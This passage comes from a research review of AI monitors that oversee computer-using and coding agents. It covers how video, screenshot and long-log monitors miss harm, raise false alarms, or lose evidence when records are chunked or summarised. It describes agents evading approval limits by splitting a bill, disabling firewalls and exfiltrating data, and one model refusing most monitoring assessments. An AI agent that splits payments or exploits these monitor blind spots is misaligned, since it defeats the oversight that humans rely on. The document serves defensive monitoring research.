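| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.466 | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.4, with 64 frames | 0.299 | 0.013 |
| CLIP, an older model that matches images to text | 0.332 | 0.269 |
| CLIP to find likely parts, then Qwen3.5-9B | not given | 0.354 |

GPT-5.4's result is weak evidence about its ability. In a video of average length, its 64 frames are 71 seconds apart, so a nine-second event would appear in one of them only about 13% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's result is better evidence, because its 2,048 frames were about two seconds apart and should have shown almost every event several times.

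Qwen3.5-9B could recognise the events when it had little to search through, scoring 0.572 when the researchers cut the video to 30 seconds around the event. They attributed 85 of the 100 full-video failures they examined to the model looking in the wrong part of the video, and 11 to it misplacing the start or end.

The last row of the table shows that dividing the work between two models can help. CLIP compared the description with one frame per second and picked the three best matches. Qwen3.5-9B then examined about six minutes of video around them. A monitor could do the same with a description such as "a payment to this supplier", but it would first need a reason to look for those payments.

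### Putting two events in order

Two frames can show that two things happened without showing which came first. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames, and the lamp is on and the notebook is open in the later ones. The correct answer is that the order is unclear, unless another frame shows one change without the other.

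Feng and colleagues built 579 sets of this kind from real videos of people handling objects. Each set paired the same question with different frames. When the frames established the order, the best open-weight models were nearly as accurate as three proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. When the frames did not, each proprietary model correctly declined to give an order at least 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the best open-weight model and no more than 70% for most open-weight models.

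The open-weight models mostly declined to name an order when the frames showed neither action, but most of them named one anyway once they saw at least one of the two. Football viewers made a similar mistake when they reported a kick because they had seen the ball fly, although the models were guessing about order rather than about a missing moment. Models that reasoned before answering did better, mainly because they became better at telling whether the frames were sufficient.

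The episodes were short, typically with 17 seconds between the first and last frames. In a recording sampled every 56 seconds, a travel agent's distance check and booking could easily both fall between two frames. A monitor that had to say whether the check came before or after the booking might then approve a booking that broke the rule, so it needs the option to report that the frames don't show the order.

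### Counting repeated actions

Current models find it harder to count actions than to order them, at least when the actions are quick. *VideoACE* (2026) tests each model on brief, detailed actions, once in a single pass and once as an agent that can work through the video in several steps.

| Model | Order, single pass | Order, as an agent | Counting, single pass | Counting, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
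| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.1% | 91.6% | 42.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.2% | 91.2% | 42.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 65.2% | 78.0% | 45.2% | 60.7% |

Only 84 of the questions involved counting, so small gaps between models' scores are weak evidence of a real difference in ability. But all three models improved a lot when they worked in several steps.

Models could miscount repeated actions because the frames they receive leave out some of the repetitions. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested this with exercise videos of 1 to 20 repetitions. With 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven open models came within one of the correct count in 22.2% of clips, while a program built for counting did so in 65.6%. Missing frames were not the whole problem, because even when the models received eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error grew from 2.9 at five repetitions to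 7.9 at twenty.

They also found that the models' internal states held more information about the count than their answers did. The answers clustered around a few numbers. This suggests a monitor should use a separate program to keep the total, and use the video model only to identify each payment.

A split bill may involve only a few payments, which should be easier to count, but even with one to six repetitions, the two best open models came within one of the correct count only about 62% of the time. An error of one can matter. If a monitor counts one $3,100 payment instead of two, the total appears to be under the $5,000 limit.

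People are far better than AI models at some kinds of counting. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tested counting of objects rather than repeated actions. People gave the exact number for 90.8% of videos and the best models did so for 26.9%, though the people could pause and rewind while the models saw ten frames.

### Slow changes

Tests of AI models on changes as gradual as the couch's change of colour are hard to find. The closest is *M³-Verse* (2025), in which models compare two videos of the same place, before and after a change. The parts of the models that process images registered the changes, but the models tended to lose these details over long videos.

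Sampling could make a slow change easier for a model to detect than for a person, because the model has the first and last frames of an eight-hour recording available at once, and they may look very different. But the model still has to compare them, and an instruction to describe what is happening now would not prompt it to.

Models may also describe what usually happens instead of what the video shows. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly missed lane changes in driving videos and repeatedly described the vehicle as staying in its lane. They correctly identified which of six camera movements a video showed 13.7% to 24.3% of the time, compared with 98% for people and about 17% for guessing. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and these movements are much faster than gradual drift. If newer models share this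 tendency, a monitor could describe a drifting agent as continuing its task.

### Joining evidence from distant moments

A monitor looking for a split bill has to find several moments, recognise that they belong together and add them up. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless versions of this task, such as counting the yellow cards in a whole football match. The videos were all longer than 30 minutes, and the evidence for a question was spread over nearly 14 minutes on average.

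| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| List every relevant item (a score that penalises both omissions and false entries) | 78.6% | 30.0% (GPT-5) |
| Give the exact count | 83.0% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Counting accuracy fell sharply as the number of separate pieces of evidence increased, and several models scored close to zero. Models given only a transcript of the speech did worse than those given the video, so the questions depended on what the video showed.

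Part of the gap comes from sampling. The proprietary models received 128 frames, about 27 seconds apart in a video of average length, while a typical piece of evidence lasted 17 seconds. At that spacing, at least one frame would show a given piece about 64% of the time, and the frames would capture all three pieces in a set of three only about a quarter of the time. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more frames improved its accuracy up to a point, then reduced it. Asking models to list the items before counting them helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.5% to 22.2%.

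All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *4DMemory* (2026) tested newer ones as agents that answered questions about single television episodes, seasons and whole series. GPT-5.6 scored 87.9% on episodes and 12.5% on whole series, but Grok 4.6 and Muse 1.1 scored 100% on whole series. Only 24 questions covered whole series, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system is reliable. The results do show that some recent agents can combine evidence across very long stretches of video, while others that do well on single episodes cannot.

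### Video anomaly detection

Researchers in automated surveillance call the task of finding suspicious activity in video "video anomaly detection". A detector typically scores how unusual each frame or short clip looks, and researchers compare the scores with labels that mark when something abnormal happened. The labels usually cover visible incidents, such as a fight, a road accident, a burglary or someone cycling through a pedestrian area.

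Some datasets label only the whole video as normal or abnormal and leave the detector to learn which part matters, but a whole-video label does not mean the harm is spread across the video. A video labelled "shoplifting" may contain twenty minutes of ordinary shopping and three seconds in which someone hides a bottle under a coat, and those three seconds are enough to identify the theft.

In a staged theft, by contrast, one person might leave a back door unlocked, a second ask the staff for help, and a third carry out a box that looks like a delivery. Someone preparing a burglary might walk past the same entrance on four days. If every clip looks like normal activity, a detector that scores clips separately can do no better than guess, because of the limit described earlier.

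A fair test of a video monitor on such harm would label each series of clips as a whole and include harmless counterparts, such as a neighbour who walks past the entrance every day on the way to work. The questions in the long-video benchmarks above are about ordinary events, so they cannot show how a monitor would do on this test. They do measure skills that the monitor would need, such as finding the visits and recognising that the same person made them.

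### Monitoring agents that use computers

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of monitors for agents that operate computers. The agents were given 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user account. A monitor judged the agent's work at each step, and a single alarm counted as a catch. Monitors based on four models, the newest being Claude 4 Sonnet, caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Summarising the agent's interactions and then judging the summaries together improved this by up to 13%.

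A catch rate of 77% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, especially when the monitor can raise an alarm at every step. The result also doesn't measure how well monitors read screens, because the agents in the main runs worked through a text terminal. Many of the tasks had an openly harmful goal that a single command could achieve.

One of their examples is closer to distributed harm. An agent created a folder and copied a user's pictures into it, preparing to send them out of the system without permission. A monitor that saw only the commands classified them as harmless, since someone making a backup might run the same ones. A monitor that also saw the agent's instructions and reasoning flagged them. But the instructions described the transfer as stealthy and unauthorised, so this monitor did not have to infer the plan from the steps.

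Jones and colleagues have since released 132 human-verified trajectories in which agents caused harm while doing ordinary tasks on a computer. In one case, a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent changed the login settings for the entire system, making it less secure. These trajectories could be useful for testing monitors that read screenshots.

A screenshot monitor also has to read the screen correctly. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles and attributed 57.1% of their failures to misreading the screenshot and 7.4% to errors in using the interface. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Models also often misread the results of their own actions. The most common mistake was misjudging depth in a three-dimensional scene, which would rarely matter in office software, so the failure rates probably overstate the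 problem there.

Evidence from simpler images supports this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, using text and still images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The top five models made few errors on a single try, answering 96% to 98% of questions correctly, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on every try.

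Even a monitor that misread only 1% of the 2,880 screenshots from an eight-hour session would misread about 29 of them. Most of these errors might be harmless, but one wrong digit in an amount or invoice number could hide a split bill or cause a false alarm.

An action log avoids many of these problems. If it records the amount, payee, invoice number and time of each payment, a simple program can add up the payments for each bill. The log also shows whether the distance check came before the booking, which two screenshots might not. It can also include background commands that never appear on screen. However, King and colleagues found that a misleading tool may hide some of its activity even from the agent's own log.

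Screenshots are most useful when the log is hard to interpret. The screen-operating agents that Tian and colleagues tested controlled the mouse by giving coordinates, so a log of their actions might record where an agent clicked but not whether the button there was labelled "Save draft" or "Send payment". A screenshot from just before the click would show the label and any warning on the screen. To monitor such agents, a system needs screenshots matched to log entries by time, with exact figures taken from the log where available.

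## How the length of a record affects an AI monitor

An action log gives a monitor exact figures, but a long session produces a long log. Records of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, roughly five times the length of the first Harry Potter book. This length can cause three problems. The monitor may overlook a relevant step among thousands of others. It may find the relevant steps but combine them wrongly, for instance by leaving one payment out of a total. Or it may flag sessions because their records are long, harmless ones as readily as harmful ones.

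### Overlooking one harmful step

Earlier tests of monitors rarely used records longer than 100,000 tokens. Martin and Roger (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on much longer ones. They made some by taking a harmless record of coding work and adding a plainly harmful action to one of the agent's commands, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. They made others by taking test records in which an agent disables a firewall and adding harmless coding work before them, or both before and after them.

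Each monitor read the whole record and answered whether it contained harmful actions. With 800,000 tokens of harmless work in front of the firewall records, the three models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original records.

How serious such an increase is depends on how many actions the monitor already missed. A monitor whose miss rate rose 30-fold, from 1% to 30%, would still catch 70%, while one whose miss rate doubled from 30% to 60% would catch only 40%.

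Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model to keep the false alarm rate below 2% on harmless records, but did not measure the rate precisely. Their comparisons of one model at different lengths are therefore more reliable than their comparisons between models. Some of the extra misses could come from a model raising fewer alarms on all records, harmful or harmless, rather than from it being less able to recognise harm.

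The monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the record. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the firewall record and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. The catch rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but much less.

The researchers then tried several ways to improve the monitors.

| Change | Effect on detection |
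|---|---|
| More reasoning | Usually helped, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing on the lengthened firewall records, and Opus 4.6 did not use its larger allowance |
| A reminder after each tool call to look for harmful actions | Helped with obvious harmful commands, but not with firewall records that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side |
| Repeated checks as the record grows | Helped, and frequent checks helped more, because the monitor could read a harmful action soon after it happened |
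| Training GPT-4.1 on records with planted commands | Helped a lot with similar commands, but made no significant difference on the firewall records |

Repeated checks take a lot of computation if the monitor rereads the whole record so far each time. A monitor that checked an 800,000-token record after every 100,000 tokens would read 3.6 million tokens in total. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm.

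Martin and Roger also trained GPT-4.1 on invented logs, including a company's spending approvals and a policy on which employees needed approval for which transactions. The approvals task resembles checking the accounts agent's payments. Training made the model slightly better at finding planted commands but worse on the firewall records, so practice with approval rules did not make it a better monitor in general.

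Martin and Roger note that all the harmful acts in these tests occupied a short stretch of the record, and they suggest that harm spread over the whole record could be even harder to detect. They did not test this, but arithmetic supports it. If a monitor had a 70% chance of noticing each of three split payments, independently of the others, it would notice all three only 34% of the time.

Newer models are much better at finding passages in long texts. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million. The best current monitors may therefore miss fewer actions than the models Martin and Roger tested. But in the eight-needle test, the model is given a description of the passage to find, such as the second poem on a certain topic, whereas a monitor has only a general description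 of harm and must recognise that a particular step fits it.

The length of a record affects some monitors more than others. The drop was smaller for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. A company would therefore need to test its own monitor on records as long as those its agents produce.

### Similar steps as distractions

A longer record usually contains more steps that resemble the important one, so the effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of distraction. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the two with a simple lookup task, in which a model must find the value for a given key in a text of 512 to 32,000 tokens. At each length, the researchers surrounded the answer with either neutral material or statements in the same format as the answer.

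When inputs were equally long, the loss in performance depended on what the surrounding text contained and on how much attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input as it produces a reply) the model gave the answer. The worst distractions were statements that gave a different value for the same key. Just one made the loss 9 to 110 times as large.

If this also holds for monitors, the accounts agent's three payments would be harder to find among 200 other supplier payments than among the same amount of text about late deliveries. Removing irrelevant emails from the record might then help less than sorting the payments by bill. But the longest texts in this experiment were much shorter than Martin and Roger's records, so length could still have a separate effect at several hundred thousand tokens.

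### Combining many items

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out a total across a whole document, which is a different skill from finding a passage in it. Part of the benchmark joins many short texts, each with a date and a user ID, into one long document. The model might have to say which category of text is most common, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. The document doesn't label the texts by category, so the model has to classify them before it can count or compare them.

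Another part uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. The transcripts run from 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. Fans of the show had already recorded the correct answers by hand.

Bertsch and colleagues kept the individual classifications easy by removing any short text that two weaker models both classified wrongly. Most models still scored below 50% when the input was 128,000 tokens long, which the researchers traced to difficulty identifying and combining the relevant information.

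Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 both the short-text part of Oolong and RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests finding.

| Length in tokens | RULER | Oolong | Oolong, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.954 | 0.718 | 0.226 |
| 40,000 | 0.954 | 0.600 | 0.184 |
| 160,000 | 0.929 | 0.556 | 0.191 |
| 320,000 | 0.954 | 0.479 | 0.161 |

Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions, so small differences between neighbouring lengths mean little. But the gap between the two benchmarks grows from 24 points at 10,000 tokens to 48 at 320,000. A good score for finding passages is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could add up an agent's payments over a long session.

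Oolong's scores also need careful interpretation because wrong numerical answers earn partial credit. Each numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the size of the error, so being off by one earns 0.75 and being off by two earns 0.56. A model can therefore score fairly well while making the small counting errors that matter for a split bill.

Sandlund also trained a small model to pass pieces of a document to copies of itself, each of which could hold at most 8,000 tokens. The small model did roughly as well as GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of many items at once. It found every item in RULER's simple search tasks at all lengths. On a task of finding the most common words, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because its copies lost information when they combined their counts.

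*LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50 Oolong questions with 128,000 tokens each. The model answered 64% correctly when it read the text directly, and 70% to 86% when it used software that let it work through the text in several steps. The best result came from a small coding agent and cost about $0.22 per question, compared with $0.69 for direct reading.

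With 50 questions, 64% and 70% differ by only three answers, but 64% and 86% differ by eleven. On the benchmark's own four tasks, every version of the software helped in some cases and hurt in others.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) also shows that a text's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with about 128,000 tokens or more, but did much worse on harder versions. A monitor that reliably finds a forbidden command in a record that long could still fail to check whether the actions in it followed a complicated approval rule.

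Even in short texts, models count less accurately when there are more items to count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count planted items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without extended reasoning, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages was 100% for three items, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Extended reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the models tested, but accuracy still fell as passages got longer.

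A simple model of this treats counting as a chain of steps in which any error spoils the answer. If each of N items has the same independent chance γ of causing an error, then

chance of a correct count ≈ (1 − γ)ᴺ

If γ were 2%, a model would count three items correctly 94% of the time and twenty items 67% of the time. If a longer text raised γ to 5%, those figures would fall to 86% and 36%. A bill split into twenty payments would therefore be harder to total than one split into three, although twenty payments to one supplier might be more noticeable.

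A model that reasons at length can run out of room before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, often did this when it tried to label every text in an Oolong document. In a sample of 2,400 attempts, 56.3% contained no answer. For GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, a higher reasoning setting made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. A company that uses a reasoning model as a monitor would have to decide what to do when the monitor returns no verdict.

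In all these tests, the question tells the model what to count, which a monitor would have to work out for itself.

### Rejecting more without recognising more

A monitor can also fail by raising too many alarms. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. They asked how many actions a monitor should review at once.

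They started with correct plans for customer service at an online shop and for tasks that use several apps. They paired each plan with a harmful version, made by replacing one action that changes data with a wrong one. The wrong action might exchange an order for an item the customer didn't want, cancel another customer's order, or change an address without being asked. The software would have accepted all of these actions.

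The monitor judged each version separately, in reviews of one, two, three, five and eight actions. Each review ended with the only action that differed between the two versions, so a monitor that rejected both had not recognised the error. The table gives each monitor's informedness.

| Monitor | Shop, 1 action | Shop, 2 actions | Shop, 8 actions | Apps, 1 action | Apps, 2 actions | Apps, 8 actions |
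|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.346 | 0.602 | 0.035 | 0.501 | 0.336 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.277 | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.666 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.781 | 0.674 | −0.010 | 0.410 | 0.255 | 0.199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.953 | 0.806 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.375 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.858 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

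All six monitors did best when reviewing one or two actions, in both the shop and app tasks. In the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of the errors and rejected 3.2% of the correct plans when it reviewed one action, but it rejected every plan when it reviewed eight. The false alarm rates for the shop tasks are imprecise because they rest on at most 31 correct plans, but the app tasks, which had 200, showed the same pattern.

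In the shop tasks, Llama-3.3-70B got worse at telling harmful records from harmless ones when the record grew from one action to eight. Its catch rate rose from 76.5% to 97.0%, which alone would suggest improvement, but its false alarm rate rose from 41.9% to 93.5%.

Missing information explains much of this. Suppose the agent plans to look up an order and then exchange one of its items. If the monitor reviews only the exchange, after the lookup has run, it can check the item number against the result. If it reviews both actions before either runs, it has no result to check against. A review of eight actions may contain several lookups like this. Han and colleagues told the monitors not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but in long reviews the monitors increasingly gave missing or unverifiable evidence as their reason for rejecting a plan.

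To test this explanation, the researchers put the missing results back. In the shop tasks with eight actions, Llama-3.3-70B's false alarm rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Its catch rate also fell, from 97.0% to about 78%, because it had made many of its earlier catches by rejecting nearly everything. Informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490. When the researchers instead added meaningless text of similar length, the false alarm rate was 96.8%.

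The longer reviews in this experiment contained fewer tokens because the researchers withheld more results from them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewing many actions before they run, but not about reading a long finished record. Missing results explain only part of the rise in false alarms. In the app tasks, restoring the available results removed 38% of the rise, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

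A company could not restore the results this way because the actions would not have run yet. Han and colleagues gave the monitor predicted results instead, but with eight actions this recovered almost none of the improvement.

Each pair differed by one wrong action, so the study does not measure distributed harm. A monitor that sees only one or two steps may have no evidence of a split bill, as the limit based on total variation distance implies, so it would be a mistake to conclude that monitors should see so little. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a monitor reviewing one action also received the earlier actions and their results. With the same information, a monitor reviewing the second $3,100 payment could look back at the first.

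Errors in the middle of a plan were also harder to catch. In reviews of eight actions, Qwen2.5-14B caught all the errors in the last position but only 23.7% of those in the fourth. The monitor's output gave how much of the plan was safe, counting from the start, so it could flag a later action and still approve an earlier error. The table covers only errors in the last position, so the eight-action results are worse than it suggests.

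### Too few alarms or too many

Martin and Roger's monitors missed more as records got longer, whereas Han and colleagues' monitors rejected more as reviews got longer. The difference may come from what the monitors read. Martin and Roger gave their monitors finished records, which included the results of the agent's actions, and asked about harm in general. Han and colleagues' monitors had to approve actions before the results were available.

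Finished records can also make a monitor too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* tested lengthened records of an agent making bank transfers. When the records were longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless ones higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. So whether a monitor is too suspicious or not suspicious enough seems to depend on the monitor and the task, and a company can't correct for the error without testing the monitor on harmless records of the same length.

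A different threshold helps only if the monitor still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. To check this, Han and colleagues asked monitors for a suspicion score instead of a verdict. In the shop tasks, AUC fell sharply for every monitor between two and eight actions, and no threshold could make up the loss. In the app tasks, Han and colleagues detected no change in AUC for five of the six monitors, which suggests that the monitors had mainly become stricter. Even there, the new thresholds tested closed at most half of the gap to one-action reviews.

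### Near-perfect results on short conversations

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) provides the best evidence that a current model can connect messages that look harmless separately. The study used 2,520 invented conversations between agents, with planted messages that supported a prohibited action such as disabling backups. GPT-6 Astra named all the planted messages and no others in 2,516 of the conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did the same in all 1,779 conversations it answered, but it refused to answer for the other 741.

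Some of these conversations contained no distributed harm as defined earlier. Chidichimo used seven arrangements of planted messages, with 360 harmful conversations for each. In four arrangements, a single message could support the action by itself, even when other messages duplicated it or supplied the information it combined. The other three arrangements required two or three messages together. Astra failed on at most four of these 1,080 conversations, so its success did not depend on the easier arrangements.

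The conversations were short, with 10, 30 or 50 messages. Chidichimo's own method for tracing a decision rereads nearly the whole conversation once for each message. It processed an average of about 143,000 tokens per 50-message conversation, so those conversations must have averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens. Martin and Roger placed more than 250 times as much harmless text before a harmful action.

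Chidichimo also told Astra which prohibited action had occurred, and gave it the deciding agent's instructions and the conversation. Astra had to name every message that contributed to the action, without being told how many there were. For the accounts agent, this would be like telling an auditor that a particular $9,300 bill had bypassed approval and asking which payments were responsible.

In a separate test that is closer to monitoring, Chidichimo gave the models the policy and the conversation without saying that anything was wrong, and asked how likely the messages were to lead to the forbidden action. The comparison cases included decoys in which the facts did not connect. In one, the logs went to a system called Kestrel but the maintenance concerned a system called Harrow.

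| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate on decoys | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 0% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 0% | 0.98 |

These rates use a threshold of 50% probability. Astra's drop from almost 100% to 66% shows that explaining a known violation is easier than recognising one, though the threshold explains part of the drop. A lower threshold would have given Astra a catch rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 13%. Gemini's result is strong evidence that a model can combine separate facts and reject close imitations when the text is short and the policy is explicit.

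Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 1,772 of the 2,520 harmful conversations and 1,592 of the decoys. If a company treated each refusal as an alarm, Fable's catch rate would be 77% and its false alarm rate 63%. A model's safeguards can therefore make it a poor monitor for material it might otherwise judge well.

Chidichimo also tried longer conversations: 140 with 100 messages, 70 with 200 and 9 with 500. When Chidichimo removed the messages that Astra identified and reran the deciding agent, the share of runs with a violation fell from 47% to 1% at both 100 and 200 messages, and from 33% to 3% at 500. So Astra was still finding messages that mattered. But by the same calculation, even the 500-message conversations averaged fewer than 10,000 tokens.

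To detect a split bill, a monitor has to connect about as many items as in Chidichimo's conversations, but with a similar amount of other work around them as in Martin and Roger's records. Oolong may overstate how hard it is to add up three payments, since many of its questions require counting across every item in a document. A more direct test would scatter a few related steps through several hundred thousand tokens of similar work and include harmless records of the same length for comparison. It would ask the monitor whether anything was wrong without telling it which action to look for.

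## Dividing a record and adding up weak evidence

A company can divide a long record into chunks, replace parts of it with summaries, or extract the steps or facts that matter, so that its monitor doesn't have to read the whole record at once. Each method also determines which steps the monitor can compare. A method that makes one harmful command easier to find may therefore make it harder to notice that a bill was split into smaller ones.

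Suppose the accounts agent's session produces a record of 600,000 tokens. The bill for $9,300 arrives in the first block of 100,000 tokens, and the agent makes its three payments of $3,100 in the second, fourth and sixth blocks. The monitor's design determines what it reads when it reaches the third payment.

| Design | What the monitor reads at the third payment |
|---|---|
| Separate chunks | The latest 100,000 tokens, with one payment in them |
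| Chunks with a running summary | The latest 100,000 tokens and a short summary of everything before them |
| Growing prefixes | The whole record so far, with the bill and all three payments |
| Extraction followed by judgment | The steps that another model picked out as suspicious |
| Ledger of facts | A table with one row for each payment |

### Separate chunks

In the simplest design, the monitor scores each chunk independently, and the trajectory receives the highest score. This suits harm that happens in one place, because a forbidden command has less text around it in a chunk than in the full record.

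However, dividing the record hides the split bill. One chunk contains the bill and three others contain one payment each, so no chunk has two payments to add together. Overlapping the chunks wouldn't help, because the payments are about 200,000 tokens apart. If a chunk with one instalment looks the same as a chunk with one honest payment, lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

### Summaries that carry facts forward

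A running summary can connect the chunks. After each chunk, the monitor writes a short account of the session so far and reads it with the next chunk. The monitor can still work out the $9,300 total if the summary contains a line such as "paid $3,100 towards bill 4471, which is for $9,300". A line such as "paid several suppliers, each within the limit" is accurate but omits the amounts and the bill number needed to find the total. The monitor has to decide which details to record at the first payment, when nothing is wrong yet.

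Repeated rewriting adds to the risk. Suppose each update has an independent 95% chance of preserving any given fact. By the time the monitor reads the sixth chunk, the bill has passed through five updates, the first payment through four and the second through two. The chance that all three facts survive is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%.

Another option is to summarise every chunk separately and then read all the summaries together. The bill and the three payments would each pass through only one summary. If each again has a 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all four survive is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic used to check for misuse of its models that operate computers. It condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred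 tokens. A second summary then covers many interactions, usually from a single user. The aim is to detect harm such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement, on its own, could come from someone testing a website.

Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. Each rating covered a single interaction, so a summary of one payment could be rated complete enough even if it omitted the bill number that links that payment to the others. The second-stage summary cites specific interactions, so a reviewer can return to the original text. Tian and colleagues used the same method for their monitors and found that it helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

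### Training a monitor to remember

In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a running summary called ShadowMem. Before each action, a small model updates a written memory of anything relevant to safety. The same model, with different instructions, then reads only the memory and the proposed action, and approves or blocks the action.

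In one example, an agent finds a strategy document, looks up an outside contact and tries to email the document to that person. The memory first records that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge approves the two searches and blocks the email.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against attacks that chain ordinary-looking actions together.

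| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the full record, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Judge reads the full record, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Judge reads the memory, neither part trained | 0% | 0% |
| Judge reads the memory, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Judge reads the memory, both parts trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

Without training, the version with a memory blocked everything, and so did a version built on the more capable GPT-5-mini, so training made a large difference. The benefit of the memory is less certain because the test was small. All the attack figures are multiples of 1/24, so the gap between 16.7% and 8.3% may come from only two attacks.

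The training method addresses the problem of the first payment. Wang and colleagues rewarded each memory update for a correct next verdict and for correct verdicts later in the session. When they rewarded it only for the next verdict, 12.5% of attacks succeeded instead of 8.3%. They also penalised long memories, but a memory can be too short to be useful. When they doubled the usual penalty, the share of attacks that succeeded rose to 20.8% and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 83.3%.

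ShadowMem's instructions also describe known attack patterns. Without those descriptions, 20.8% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that the monitor would do worse against an unfamiliar kind of harm. The attacks averaged 3.4 turns and none had more than 24, so the results are weak evidence about sessions with thousands of steps.

*TRACE* (2026) presents a system that compresses the trajectory into a model's internal representation instead of a written memory. One of its three test sets is R-Judge, where Hu and Wang's classifier did well using only the length of each record. A good result on R-Judge alone would therefore not show that such a system had preserved the right evidence.

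### Growing prefixes and selected steps

A monitor that rereads the whole record at every check has the bill and $6,200 of payments in its context once the agent makes the second payment. This avoids losing details through summarising, but the monitor still has to find the payments among hundreds of thousands of tokens and think of adding them up.

OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. To test its new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI gave no catch rate or false alarm rate, and the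 agent did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor improved.

Extraction followed by judgment is meant to reduce the amount of text to be judged. One model, the extractor, reads the whole record and copies out the steps that look suspicious. Another, the evaluator, reads only those steps and gives a suspicion score. The extractor copies the steps exactly, so the amounts remain correct. But none of the three payments looks suspicious, so the extractor might not select any of them. If it selected only one, the evaluator would see $3,100 paid towards a $9,300 bill.

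*Back to Basics* tests whether automatically generated hints can help with this. Some hints link steps that use the same file or outside resource, such as when an agent writes a file, later makes it executable, and later runs it. Others flag security-sensitive commands or actions that go beyond the user's task. For the accounts agent, a similar hint would link all payments with the same bill number.

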